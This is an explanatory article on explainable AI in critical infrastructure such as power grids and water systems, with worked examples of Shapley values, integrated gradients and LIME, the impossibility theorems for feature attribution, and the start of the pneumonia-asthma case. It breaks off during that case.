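# Explainable AI and trust in critical infrastructure: what attributing outputs to inputs reveals about bias and causal errors

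## Why operators of critical infrastructure want AI systems to be explainable

Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing why an AI system produced a particular output. Organisations that run power grids, water plants, railways and hospitals are especially interested in it because many of them now use machine learning, and the models that predict best are often ones nobody can interpret. The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one output, relative to a reference point.

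US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition dates from 2001 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), remains in force. Federal agencies recognise sixteen sectors, including energy, water, dams, transport, communications, health care and financial services. The full list is in *critical infrastructure sectors*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute.

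Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that a 2022 EU directive on resilience names eleven critical sectors, including health and banking. By contrast, the high-risk category for critical infrastructure in the EU's AI Act covers only "safety components" used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The directive's broader scope is more useful for studying explanations, because several of the best-known cases come from medicine.

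### Where machine learning is already in use

Forecasting is the most established use of AI. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that carries about 90% of the state's electric load. Its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools in operation. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big consumers, such as cryptocurrency miners, that can cut their use at short notice.

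AI is also used in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control pumps, breakers, valves and other physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, surveys these uses. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies locally. Supervisory systems use models to catch early signs of equipment trouble, and site-wide systems use them to predict when a machine will need maintenance. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of predictive maintenance at the utility Entergy Louisiana, which uses smart-meter data to predict which distribution transformers are close to failure. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages.

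Advising operators is the newest and least settled use of AI. California's grid operator has piloted an assistant that reads outage reports and relates them to other system data. Its staff otherwise do this by hand, often under time pressure. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written with grid, rail and air-traffic operators, describes a proposed assistant that would recommend ways to relieve an overloaded line. Grid engineers now mostly solve such problems themselves, trying one option after another in a simulator.

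### Programmed rules and trained models

In older forms of automation, an engineer writes the rules that the system follows. Wala (2024), in *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, gives the example of a water supply system in which a pump starts when the reservoir falls below a certain level. Anyone can read that rule to find out why the pump started, and if they think the level is wrong, they can discuss it with the person who set it.

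Machine learning, by contrast, covers systems that learn from data instead of following hard-coded instructions, according to Texas RE (2026), the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas. Engineers still choose the type of model, the inputs and the training records. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those records, and this determines how the outputs depend on the inputs. The engineers can print every number, but they cannot find a line that gives the reason for the model's behaviour, because nobody wrote that behaviour down or had a reason for it.

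ERCOT's forecasts are hard to explain even though they use ordinary techniques. The main forecast averages seven kinds of model, several of which combine many decision trees. A person can follow the if-then questions in a single small tree, but an average over many trees has no single path to follow. ERCOT also retrains the models at the start of every day on the previous 240 hours of data, so an explanation of Monday's forecast describes a model that has been replaced by Tuesday. To reconstruct a decision, an auditor would need that day's version of the model as well as that day's inputs.

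Some learned models, such as linear regressions and small decision trees, are readable, and Wala argues that critical infrastructure should prefer them. Written rules are also readable, but they can work poorly. ERCOT checks its real-time market prices for anomalies with a rule-based model, a process it describes as slow and error-prone, with some problems that could go undetected for more than six months. In August 2025 it was building a partly learned tool to improve these checks. Operators turn to machine learning because readable methods have proved inadequate somewhere, so simply advising them to avoid opaque models is not enough.

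### The argument for explanations

In *AI and Critical Systems* (2020), Laplante, Milojicic and colleagues made an early case for explainable AI in critical systems, which they define as systems whose failure could cause loss of life, serious injury, or significant loss of assets or privacy. They argue that trained AI differs from ordinary software because people use it as a black box and because training, which is only as good as its data, can introduce bias. Failures in such systems range from minor anomalies to catastrophes. The researchers therefore conclude that the software must give explainable results, and that its recommendations must be predictable and repeatable across a wide variety of inputs. A model should also detect when its confidence in a decision is too low and alert a human operator to take over.

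A system can be predictable and repeatable without anyone being able to explain it, and ordinary testing might be enough to establish both. But the worst failures are rare, which makes them hard to test for. A test covers only the conditions that the testers thought of or had on record, and Sharma and Pursiainen argue that cascading failures, in which a small disruption spreads through connected systems, often exceed anything in a model's training data. An operator who cannot test a model on enough blackouts therefore has good reason to ask what the model relies on. An explanation computed under normal conditions may reveal a dependence that looks dangerous, but it offers no assurance about how the model will behave under very different conditions.

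Grid operators also have legal and financial reasons to want explainable AI. In a conference talk, *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, Tirupati and Fu (2025), two ERCOT staff, said the software that runs the grid and its market must be reliable, reproducible, interpretable, trustworthy and traceable. Their reasons included "keeping the lights on", regulatory compliance, legal disputes, financial implications and data retention. ERCOT's software sets wholesale prices as well as balancing supply and demand. A company that disputes a price wants to know how the software calculated it, and a record of good average accuracy doesn't show that.

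The white paper that ERCOT published six months later gives explainable AI four aims: transparency, interpretability, trust and accountability, and the detection of bias. It also attributes the slow adoption of AI at ERCOT partly to poor interpretability. Power engineers, who rely on their own knowledge and experience, hesitate to follow a recommendation when they cannot see where it came from. (ERCOT has not held back on organisation, at least: it opened a new Enterprise Data and Artificial Intelligence division in January 2026, as ERCOT (2026) announced.)

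Developers, by contrast, want explanations so they can find biases, inaccuracies and unforeseen behaviour before a model goes into service. Accuracy figures help only partly. In a typical week, ERCOT's forecast of large flexible loads was off by 6.6% on average, but by 16% between 4 and 7 p.m. A developer can see from these figures when the forecast is worst, but not why. The model may give too much weight to yesterday's pattern or too little to price, or it may have a fault nobody has thought of. Accuracy figures also cannot reveal that a model is right for a bad reason, because its errors will appear only when conditions change. For systems already in service, CISA says that when people cannot follow how a model reaches its decisions, they have trouble diagnosing and correcting its errors, and recovery takes longer.

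CISA advises operators to explore explainability methods, but calls it an open question whether they would be adequate for operational technology. One difficulty is that operators may not have time to read an explanation before they must act. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline. After an overload alarm on a power line, that moment comes before the line heats and expands so far that protective equipment disconnects it. An explanation that takes longer to read than the time remaining cannot help the operator decide, though it may be useful in a later inquiry.

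### Trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude that a person holds towards a system, and researchers measure it by studying people. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues added a machine-learning assistant to contingency analysis, the routine work of checking what would happen to the grid if a line or generator failed, and measured experts' trust and workload. Trustworthiness is a set of properties of the system itself, among which Mussi and colleagues include safety, robustness, transparency, fairness, interpretability and explainability.

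Engineers' trust in a system may not match its trustworthiness. They may distrust an excellent forecast because it is new, or trust a poor one because it has happened to be accurate for a month. Explanations can affect either trust or trustworthiness. If a developer uses an explanation to find and repair a fault, the system becomes more trustworthy. If an operator reads the same explanation and feels reassured, trust increases but the system does not change. ERCOT's white paper tends to conflate these effects, promising results that are "understandable and trustworthy" as though making results understandable also made them trustworthy.

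Operators need to rely on AI appropriately, accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If a model warns of transformer failures, a crew that ignores a correct warning loses the transformer, while a crew that acts on every false one wastes time and may replace sound equipment. CISA is concerned that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed and lose the skill of running equipment by hand. ERCOT's account of hesitant engineers describes too little reliance. Finding out whether explanations improve this balance requires experiments with operators.

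### Bias, shortcuts, confounders and causal errors

Four kinds of fault come up repeatedly in arguments about what explanations can reveal. The examples below are hypothetical.

**Bias** is systematic error, in which a model's outputs are wrong in the same direction for a recognisable class of cases. Laplante and colleagues trace it to unbalanced data, which contains many examples of some kinds and few of others. If a utility trains its transformer model mainly on records from cities, where it has more sensors, the model may consistently underestimate the risk in rural districts even while its overall accuracy looks acceptable.

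A **shortcut** is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is unrelated to the task and fails elsewhere. For example, technicians at a water plant might record the vibration of healthy pumps with fixed sensors and use a portable sensor only when they suspect a fault. A model trained on those recordings could learn to recognise the portable sensor's background noise. It would score very well at that plant but miss faults at another plant where every pump has a fixed sensor.

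A **confounder** is a factor that influences both an input and the outcome, so that the two move together without one causing the other. For example, a model might use the wholesale price of electricity to forecast a data centre's consumption. Hot weather raises the price, because air conditioners across the state are running, and also increases the data centre's need for cooling. The weather is therefore a confounder that makes price and consumption rise together in the records. When the price alone goes up, the data centre may use less power.

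A **causal error** is a wrong conclusion about what changing one thing would do to another. For an operator, a model contains a causal error when its output varies with an input in a way that would mislead anyone who acted on it. Suppose crews most often inspect the transformers they already worry about. Frequent inspection will then be correlated with frequent failure, and a model may raise its estimate of risk for every extra visit. Its forecasts can be accurate as long as the crews keep their habits, but a manager who relied on them to cut inspections and lower the risk would be making a causal error.

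The last example shows why the word "error" needs care. The transformer model predicts what it was built to predict, and the number of inspections does help identify units in bad condition. Problems arise when someone uses the model to decide what to do about inspections.

### Three questions an explanation may answer

When an operator asks why a model gave some output, such as a forecast that large flexible loads will fall by 300 megawatts at five o'clock, the question can mean at least three things.

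1. **What does the output depend on in the model?** Someone could change the price fed to the model, hold the other inputs fixed, and see whether the forecast moves. The answer describes the model's behaviour from outside.
2. **By what internal process did the model reach the output?** An answer would trace the calculation itself, through the branches of the trees or the layers of a neural network. Two models can respond identically to every change of input and still compute their answers differently inside.
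3. **What causes the outcome in the world?** This concerns the loads themselves. If the price really rose, with the weather unchanged, would their owners switch off?

ERCOT's documents contain all three questions without separating them. The white paper's aim of interpretability, that users should understand how input features contribute to a prediction, belongs to the first question, and its aim of transparency, exposing a model's decision-making process, belongs to the second. Tirupati and Fu address the third when they tell their audience that explainable AI can provide insight into the factors that influence how large flexible loads behave, such as weather, time of day and price.

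That is a claim about the owners of the loads, but the attribution methods that the white paper recommends explain the model. If heat and price rose together in the training records, the model's predictions may depend on price even where heat was the cause, and a faithful attribution will accurately show that dependence. Finding out what the owners would do takes a different kind of evidence, such as a trial that varies the price, or data from days when the price moved for reasons unrelated to the weather.

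## How attribution scores are computed, and what they guarantee

An attribution splits the difference between two model outputs among the inputs. These are the outputs for the case someone wants explained and for the baseline, a reference case or average used for comparison.

A very small model can show how the main methods attribute an output to its inputs. Suppose a model forecasts a town's electricity demand from whether the day is hot and whether it is a weekday. These two yes/no inputs give four possible outputs.

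| | Weekend | Weekday |
|---|---|---|
| Not hot | 100 MW | 120 MW |
| Hot | 130 MW | 170 MW |

The case to explain is a hot weekday with a forecast of 170 MW, and the baseline is a mild weekend with a forecast of 100 MW, a difference of 70 MW. Heat alone adds 30 MW and a weekday alone adds 20 MW. The remaining 20 MW appear only when the day is both hot and a weekday, perhaps because offices then run their air conditioning. The methods differ mainly in how they treat this remainder, which statisticians call an interaction.

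### Removing one input at a time

The simplest method sets one input back to its baseline value and records how far the output falls. Without the heat, the forecast drops from 170 to 120 MW, so heat scores 50 MW. With the heat restored and the weekday changed to a weekend, the forecast drops to 130 MW, so the weekday scores 40 MW. The scores add up to 90 MW, which is 20 MW more than the 70 MW to be explained. The excess arises because the interaction between heat and weekday disappears when either input is removed, so the method counts it twice.

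Each score still correctly measures how much lower this forecast would be if only that input had its baseline value, but the score of 50 is not heat's share of the total.

Occlusion attributes a model's output to parts of an image or signal by blanking out one patch or stretch at a time. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to neural networks that sort voltage waveforms into 15 types of disturbance, such as sags and swells. They trained several networks on the same simulated waveforms from different random starting points and averaged the resulting attribution maps. The averaged map matched the true location of the disturbance better than a single network's map, although the gain depended on the type of disturbance. An attribution from a single trained network therefore partly reflects its random starting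 point.

### Shapley values

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a joint payoff among players in 1953. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on it, with inputs as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The calculation starts at the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one after another, and records the change at each step. With two inputs there are two possible orders:

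- Heat first: the forecast goes from 100 to 130 to 170 MW. Heat adds 30 and the weekday adds 40.
- Weekday first: the forecast goes from 100 to 120 to 170 MW. The weekday adds 20 and heat adds 50.

An input's Shapley value is the average of its steps over all the orders, so heat scores 40 MW and the weekday scores 30 MW. The steps in each order add up to 70 MW, so the averages must too. In effect, the method splits the 20 MW interaction equally between the two inputs.

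For the general formula, let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The bracket with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. In the example both shares are one half.

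The formula needs the model's output for every possible set of inputs, and the number of sets doubles with each input added. Two inputs require 4 outputs, and thirty require more than a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact computation is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast for every model as inputs are added. Some models have a faster exact method. In a linear model with independent inputs, for example, an input's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For most other models, software estimates the scores from a sample of orders or sets, which adds sampling error.

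### Integrated gradients

Attribution takes less computation for neural networks, because a computer can quickly calculate their gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that moves all the inputs together along a straight line from the baseline to the actual case and adds up the slopes along the way.

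This requires a model that also accepts inputs between yes and no. The formula 100 + 30h + 20w + 20hw reproduces all four forecasts, where h stands for heat and w for weekday, each running from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to heat is 30 + 20w. Along the line it rises steadily from 30 to 50, so heat's score is the average, 40. The slope with respect to the weekday is 20 + 20h, which rises steadily from 20 to 40, so the weekday's score is 30. These scores are the same as the Shapley values.

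In general, for a case x and a baseline b,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

where α is the fraction of the distance covered. Software replaces the integral with a sum over anything from about twenty steps to more than a thousand. The number of sets no longer matters, so the method can handle an image with many thousands of pixels. It cannot handle decision trees, whose outputs move in jumps and have no useful slope.

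The intermediate points can also cause trouble, because integrated gradients depend on how the model behaves at inputs such as half a weekday, which don't exist in reality or in the training records. The formula 100 + 30h + 20w + 20h²w gives the same four forecasts, but its integrated gradients are 43.3 for heat and 26.7 for the weekday. The Shapley values stay at 40 and 30 because they use only the four real cases.

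### LIME

LIME makes many altered copies of a case with some of the inputs switched off, runs the model on all of them, and fits a linear model to the results. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty for complexity, with errors weighted more heavily on copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

An equally weighted fit to the four forecasts, with no penalty, gives 95 + 40h + 30w. The coefficients again match the Shapley values, but the fitted model predicts 165 MW for the hot weekday instead of the real forecast of 170 MW. It is also 5 MW too low for the mild weekend and 5 MW too high for the other two days. A linear formula has no interaction term, so the fit spreads the error over all four cases.

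The scores depend on the weights. If the weight halves for each input switched off, the coefficients become 43.3 for heat and 33.3 for the weekday, which add up to 76.7. The user chooses how fast the weight falls, and Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's settings are heuristic.

They also worked out which weights make the regression recover the Shapley values. These weights force an exact fit at the baseline and at the actual case. In the example, the regression gives 100 + 40h + 30w, which is right for the mild weekend and the hot weekday but 10 MW too high for the hot weekend and the mild weekday. Kernel SHAP, a widely used estimation method, fits this regression to a sample of sets. Shapley values are therefore also the coefficients of a simplified model, and subtracting one from a forecast can give the wrong answer. Someone who subtracts heat's score of 40 from 170 will expect 130 MW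 on a mild weekday, but the model forecasts 120.

### What the axioms guarantee

Designers of attribution methods defend them with axioms, properties that they think any fair division should have. Three of these matter most here.

Completeness means the scores add up to the output for the actual case minus the output for the baseline. Shapley values and integrated gradients have this property. LIME generally does not, and neither does removing one input at a time, which gave scores that added up to 90 instead of 70. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. For example, a score of 40 for heat means that heat accounts for 40 MW of the 70 MW difference from the baseline.

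Linearity means that if a forecast is a weighted average of several models, its attribution is the same weighted average of their attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) recommends the property for this reason. With a linear method, an analyst could explain ERCOT's averaged forecast by computing scores for each kind of model separately and then averaging them. Linearity also implies that when inputs do not interact, each input's score depends only on its own part of the model's formula.

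Under the null-input rule, an input that never affects the output scores zero. But a zero score does not necessarily mean that the model ignores the input, because the input's effects may instead cancel out.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy a slightly different list of axioms. It includes completeness, which they call local accuracy, and consistency, which requires that an input's score not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. SHAP owes much of its authority to this result. But the result applies only after someone has decided how v(S) handles the inputs that are switched off. Each option produces its own unique set of Shapley values, and the axioms give no basis for choosing between them.

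The axioms govern how scores account for a single output. None of them guarantees that slightly increasing an input with a positive score would increase the output.

### How the baseline changes the scores

In the next table, the model and the case stay the same and only the baseline changes. The scores are Shapley values in megawatts.

| Baseline | Baseline forecast | To explain | Heat | Weekday |
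|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild weekend | 100 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Mild weekday | 120 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Hot weekend | 130 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Average of all four kinds of day | 130 | 40 | 22.5 | 17.5 |

All four rows are correct. An operator who wonders why demand will be higher than yesterday, a mild weekday, should use the second row, which attributes the whole increase to heat. If the baseline is instead last Sunday, which was hot, the whole difference is attributed to today being a weekday. A bar chart of that result would show heat at zero, which would badly mislead a reader who did not know the baseline was hot.

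Grid operators can often find a natural baseline, such as the previous day. In other fields the choice is more arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding for text models, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the actual image always scores zero, even if the model relies on it, because the formula multiplies each slope by the distance from the baseline.

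GradientSHAP avoids depending on a single baseline by computing integrated gradients from many baselines, drawn at random from past records, and averaging them. Southam, Fan and Li (2026), in *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, applied it to a model that forecasts wind power 24 hours ahead from the previous 48 hours of data. They found it useful in combination with expert knowledge but not an out-of-the-box solution. They also complain that many studies do not report how many baselines they used, which makes results hard to compare.

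An average baseline also requires a rule for filling in the inputs that are switched off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes a marginal rule, which draws the missing values from all records, from a conditional rule, which draws them only from records that match the remaining inputs. The rules agree only if the inputs are independent, so the choice matters when inputs move together, as heat and electricity prices do. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional rule, but their estimation methods usually assume independence, and most users of SHAP software get the marginal version.

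### Why methods disagree

Shapley values, integrated gradients and the equally weighted fit all gave 40 and 30, but only because the example is so small. With a third input, their scores can differ even when each is computed correctly. Suppose the town's model also has a yes/no input for evening, and adds another 24 MW only on hot weekday evenings. Shapley values give each input 8 MW of this, as do integrated gradients if the model simply multiplies the three inputs together. An equally weighted linear fit gives each input 6 MW, and removal gives each the full 24 MW.

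For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one attribution method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They worried when methods named different inputs as the most important, ranked the inputs differently or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a loan refusal where one method counted a past bankruptcy towards refusal and another counted it against refusal.

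The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods still produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being scored. LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

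Some of the disagreement makes sense given what the methods measure. On the defendants' data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs agreed little with each other. The gradient and SmoothGrad estimate how steeply the output responds to each input near the case. The other two methods multiply a slope by the input's size or its distance from a baseline, so an input with a steep slope scores low if its value is near zero or the baseline.

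How people chose between conflicting explanations is more troubling. In a second study, the researchers showed 25 academics and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When a disagreement involved SHAP, participants chose SHAP 67% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two measured how faithfully each explanation matched the model.

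Choosing between explanations by intuition is particularly risky when looking for faults. If a pump model has learned to recognise a portable sensor's background noise, the attribution that reveals this will look strange, and an engineer who prefers a sensible-looking explanation will discard it. More objective checks include scrambling a network's weights to see whether its saliency maps change.

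Another approach is to train the model so that explanation methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to do this for neural networks that lets developers control the amount of disagreement. This spares users some confusion, but it does not establish that the explanations are right, because methods that agree can still miss the same things.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that it is usually impossible to say which explanation is correct until someone chooses them. They propose a ten-item checklist to ensure that published attributions are accompanied by choices such as the baseline and the rule for missing inputs. A utility would therefore store those settings with each explanation. Otherwise, an auditor who recomputes the scores a year later may get different numbers from the same model and inputs.

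### The impossibility theorem

Disagreement is a bigger problem because even the methods with the best axioms are unreliable for an important class of questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved this.

People often use attributions to answer questions about a model's local behaviour, meaning how its output responds when one input moves within some range around its actual value. For example, they may ask whether a forecast would go up or down if the temperature were slightly higher, or whether a diagnosis would change if someone altered the watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' overall survival.

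A complete attribution method can give a score of 0 to an input that affects the output. The one-input model f(x) = 4x(1 − x) is an example, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. The output is 0 at both points, and a complete method's scores must add up to the difference between the two outputs, so the input's score must be 0. But the slope at x = 1 is −4, and lowering the input from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.36. Integrated gradients give a score of 0 because the output rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0, so the positive and negative slopes cancel exactly.

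Flipping the curve upside down, to f(x) = −4x(1 − x), changes the slope at 1 to +4. A model whose output is always 0 has a slope of 0. The score is 0 in all three cases, so no one can tell from the score alone whether raising the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It applies to any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, under two conditions. The baseline must extend beyond the local range, as a black image or a set of training records does. The class of possible models must include functions made of straight pieces joined together, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet.

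Now suppose someone uses an attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model's local behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting "rising" when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when "falling" is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models in the class. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

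so the two add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin, with one half for each, does equally well.

The proof constructs a model for any combination of local behaviour and attribution score. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's output for the actual case and its output for the baseline, so one can obtain a particular score by keeping the model fixed near the actual case and changing it elsewhere until the difference has the required value. Two models can therefore have identical attributions even if, near the actual case, increasing an input raises one model's output and lowers the other's.

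Bilodeau and colleagues offer evidence against the objection that SHAP's worst case is contrived and that models trained on real data behave better. They considered simple one-input models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For the case and baselines they chose, a complete and linear attribution had the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time.

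The second kind of evidence comes from experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks trained on each. The experiments tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether they could identify the inputs to which the output was most sensitive, for changes within 10% of the input's range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, where the learned functions may be fairly simple, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. Integrated gradients generally did worse when the baseline set every input to its average than when it set every input to its minimum.

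These results are strong evidence against reading a SHAP score as a prediction of what a small change would do. The scores still add up correctly. In the demand example, 40 and 30 sum to the 70 MW difference between the baseline and the forecast. The theorem does not cover linear models, for which all these methods recover the model's local behaviour exactly. As stated, it also excludes decision trees, because their outputs change in steps.

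### Testing the model directly

In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues checked the attributions against correct answers, which they got by making 20 copies of each case, changing one input in each copy, and running the model. They advise practitioners to take the same approach by defining the question precisely, then changing the inputs and seeing what the model does.

A single run of f(x) = 4x(1 − x) at x = 0.9 shows that the output is sensitive to the input. A single run of the town's demand model gives the forecast for a mild weekday. An engineer who suspects that the pump model relies on background noise can add that noise to recordings of healthy pumps and see whether the model reports faults.

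Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how many runs such a test needs. Suppose there is a known limit L on how steeply the output can change. To find out whether moving one input by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, the tester picks n values at random within that range. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For a 5% change in the input, a 1% change in the output and L = 1, five runs are enough for a sensitivity above 90%. If ten inputs can change together, the same sensitivity requires roughly 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

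Direct testing therefore works best when someone already has a suspicion. An engineer with hundreds of inputs and no suspicion cannot test every combination, but attributions may still help the engineer decide where to start. A high score for an unexpected input is a good reason to test it, but a score near zero doesn't rule an input out, because the effects may have cancelled.

### Results since 2025

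Later work has extended the theorem to other models and explanations, and has identified conditions under which explanations become useful. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) assumes that before seeing an explanation, a user knows the prediction and the kind of model, such as a decision tree. Many models of that kind would make the same prediction. An explanation is informative if the models that also share the explanation form a less complex set, meaning one less able to fit random data.

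By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores for a case depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one input value with that case. A deep enough tree can match all of these and still give almost any output for other cases. If the user knows the tree's depth is limited, SHAP becomes informative. This result matters for power grids because it covers a kind of model that the impossibility theorem leaves out. But it applies to single trees, and an average of many shallow trees, which some demand forecasts use, can behave like one very deep tree.

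Plain gradients have a similar weakness, despite their better results on local questions. A model can be almost linear overall but have tiny, steep ripples, in which case the slope at one point describes only the ripple. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes are limited and change gradually, or if the explanation comes with a guarantee that it holds, by a stated margin, for cases within a stated distance. A supplier could in principle provide such a guarantee with each attribution. Günther and colleagues consider current methods meaningless without one or a similar assurance that the model is simple. That is fair if the user wants to predict what the model will do next, but too harsh if the user only wants to know how one forecast differs from a baseline.

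*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that simple models can also have misleading scores. Its example is a small decision tree with two yes/no inputs, A and B. If A is yes, the output is 1 regardless of B. If A is no, the output is 1.5 when B is yes and −0.5 when B is no. In the case to explain, both inputs are yes and the output is 1. Only changing A can alter that output, so A is relevant and B is irrelevant.

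The SHAP scores are 0 for A and 0.25 for B. The baseline is the average of all four possible outputs, 0.75. Revealing A first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing B then leaves it at 1. Revealing B first raises it to 1.25, and revealing A then lowers it to 1. A's changes of 0.25 and -0.25 average to 0, while B's changes of 0 and 0.5 average to 0.25. The scores satisfy completeness because they add up to 0.25, the difference between the output and the baseline. They would badly mislead someone who wanted to know which input to change. The researchers report similar examples for models with continuous outputs, so the problem is not limited to trees.

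*The Explanation Game* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, corrects the scores by replacing v(S) while keeping Shapley's formula. The new v(S) is 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the same prediction whatever values the other inputs take, and 0 otherwise. A then scores 1 and B scores 0, as they should. For a numerical forecast, "the same" means within a tolerance that the user picks. The drawback is that the scores are no longer in megawatts, so they show which inputs keep the forecast within that tolerance but not how much each contributed to it.

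Létoffé and colleagues compared their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP on eleven datasets, measuring how much the two tools' rankings of the top five inputs overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was below 0.5 on eight datasets and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings are essentially unrelated, which slightly overstates the result, since the overlap was 0.70 and 0.84 on two datasets. They also argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many studies that rely on SHAP. That seems right for studies that used a low score to rule out an input, but less so for those that only described how a prediction differed from the average.

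Correlated inputs also limit what attribution scores can guarantee. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that no ranking of such inputs can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once.

The corrected scores are also hard to compute exactly. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for some very simple classifiers. Any score that is zero exactly when an input is irrelevant would answer that question, so computing it is in general at least as hard. For complex models, nuSHAP avoids this difficulty by checking the model's outputs on a sample of cases instead of every possible case. A score of zero then shows only that the input is irrelevant within the sample, and a sample of ordinary operating days is unlikely to include a blackout.

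## A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to work out which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Pneumonia had led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, and treating it cost over $3 billion that year. The researchers planned to estimate each patient's risk of death from what a doctor can learn at the first examination, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients.

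*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. The models included logistic regression (a linear model for yes/no outcomes), a neural network with about 600 internal weights, and a program that learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example of such a rule, which predicts high risk if a patient's systolic blood pressure is below 60.

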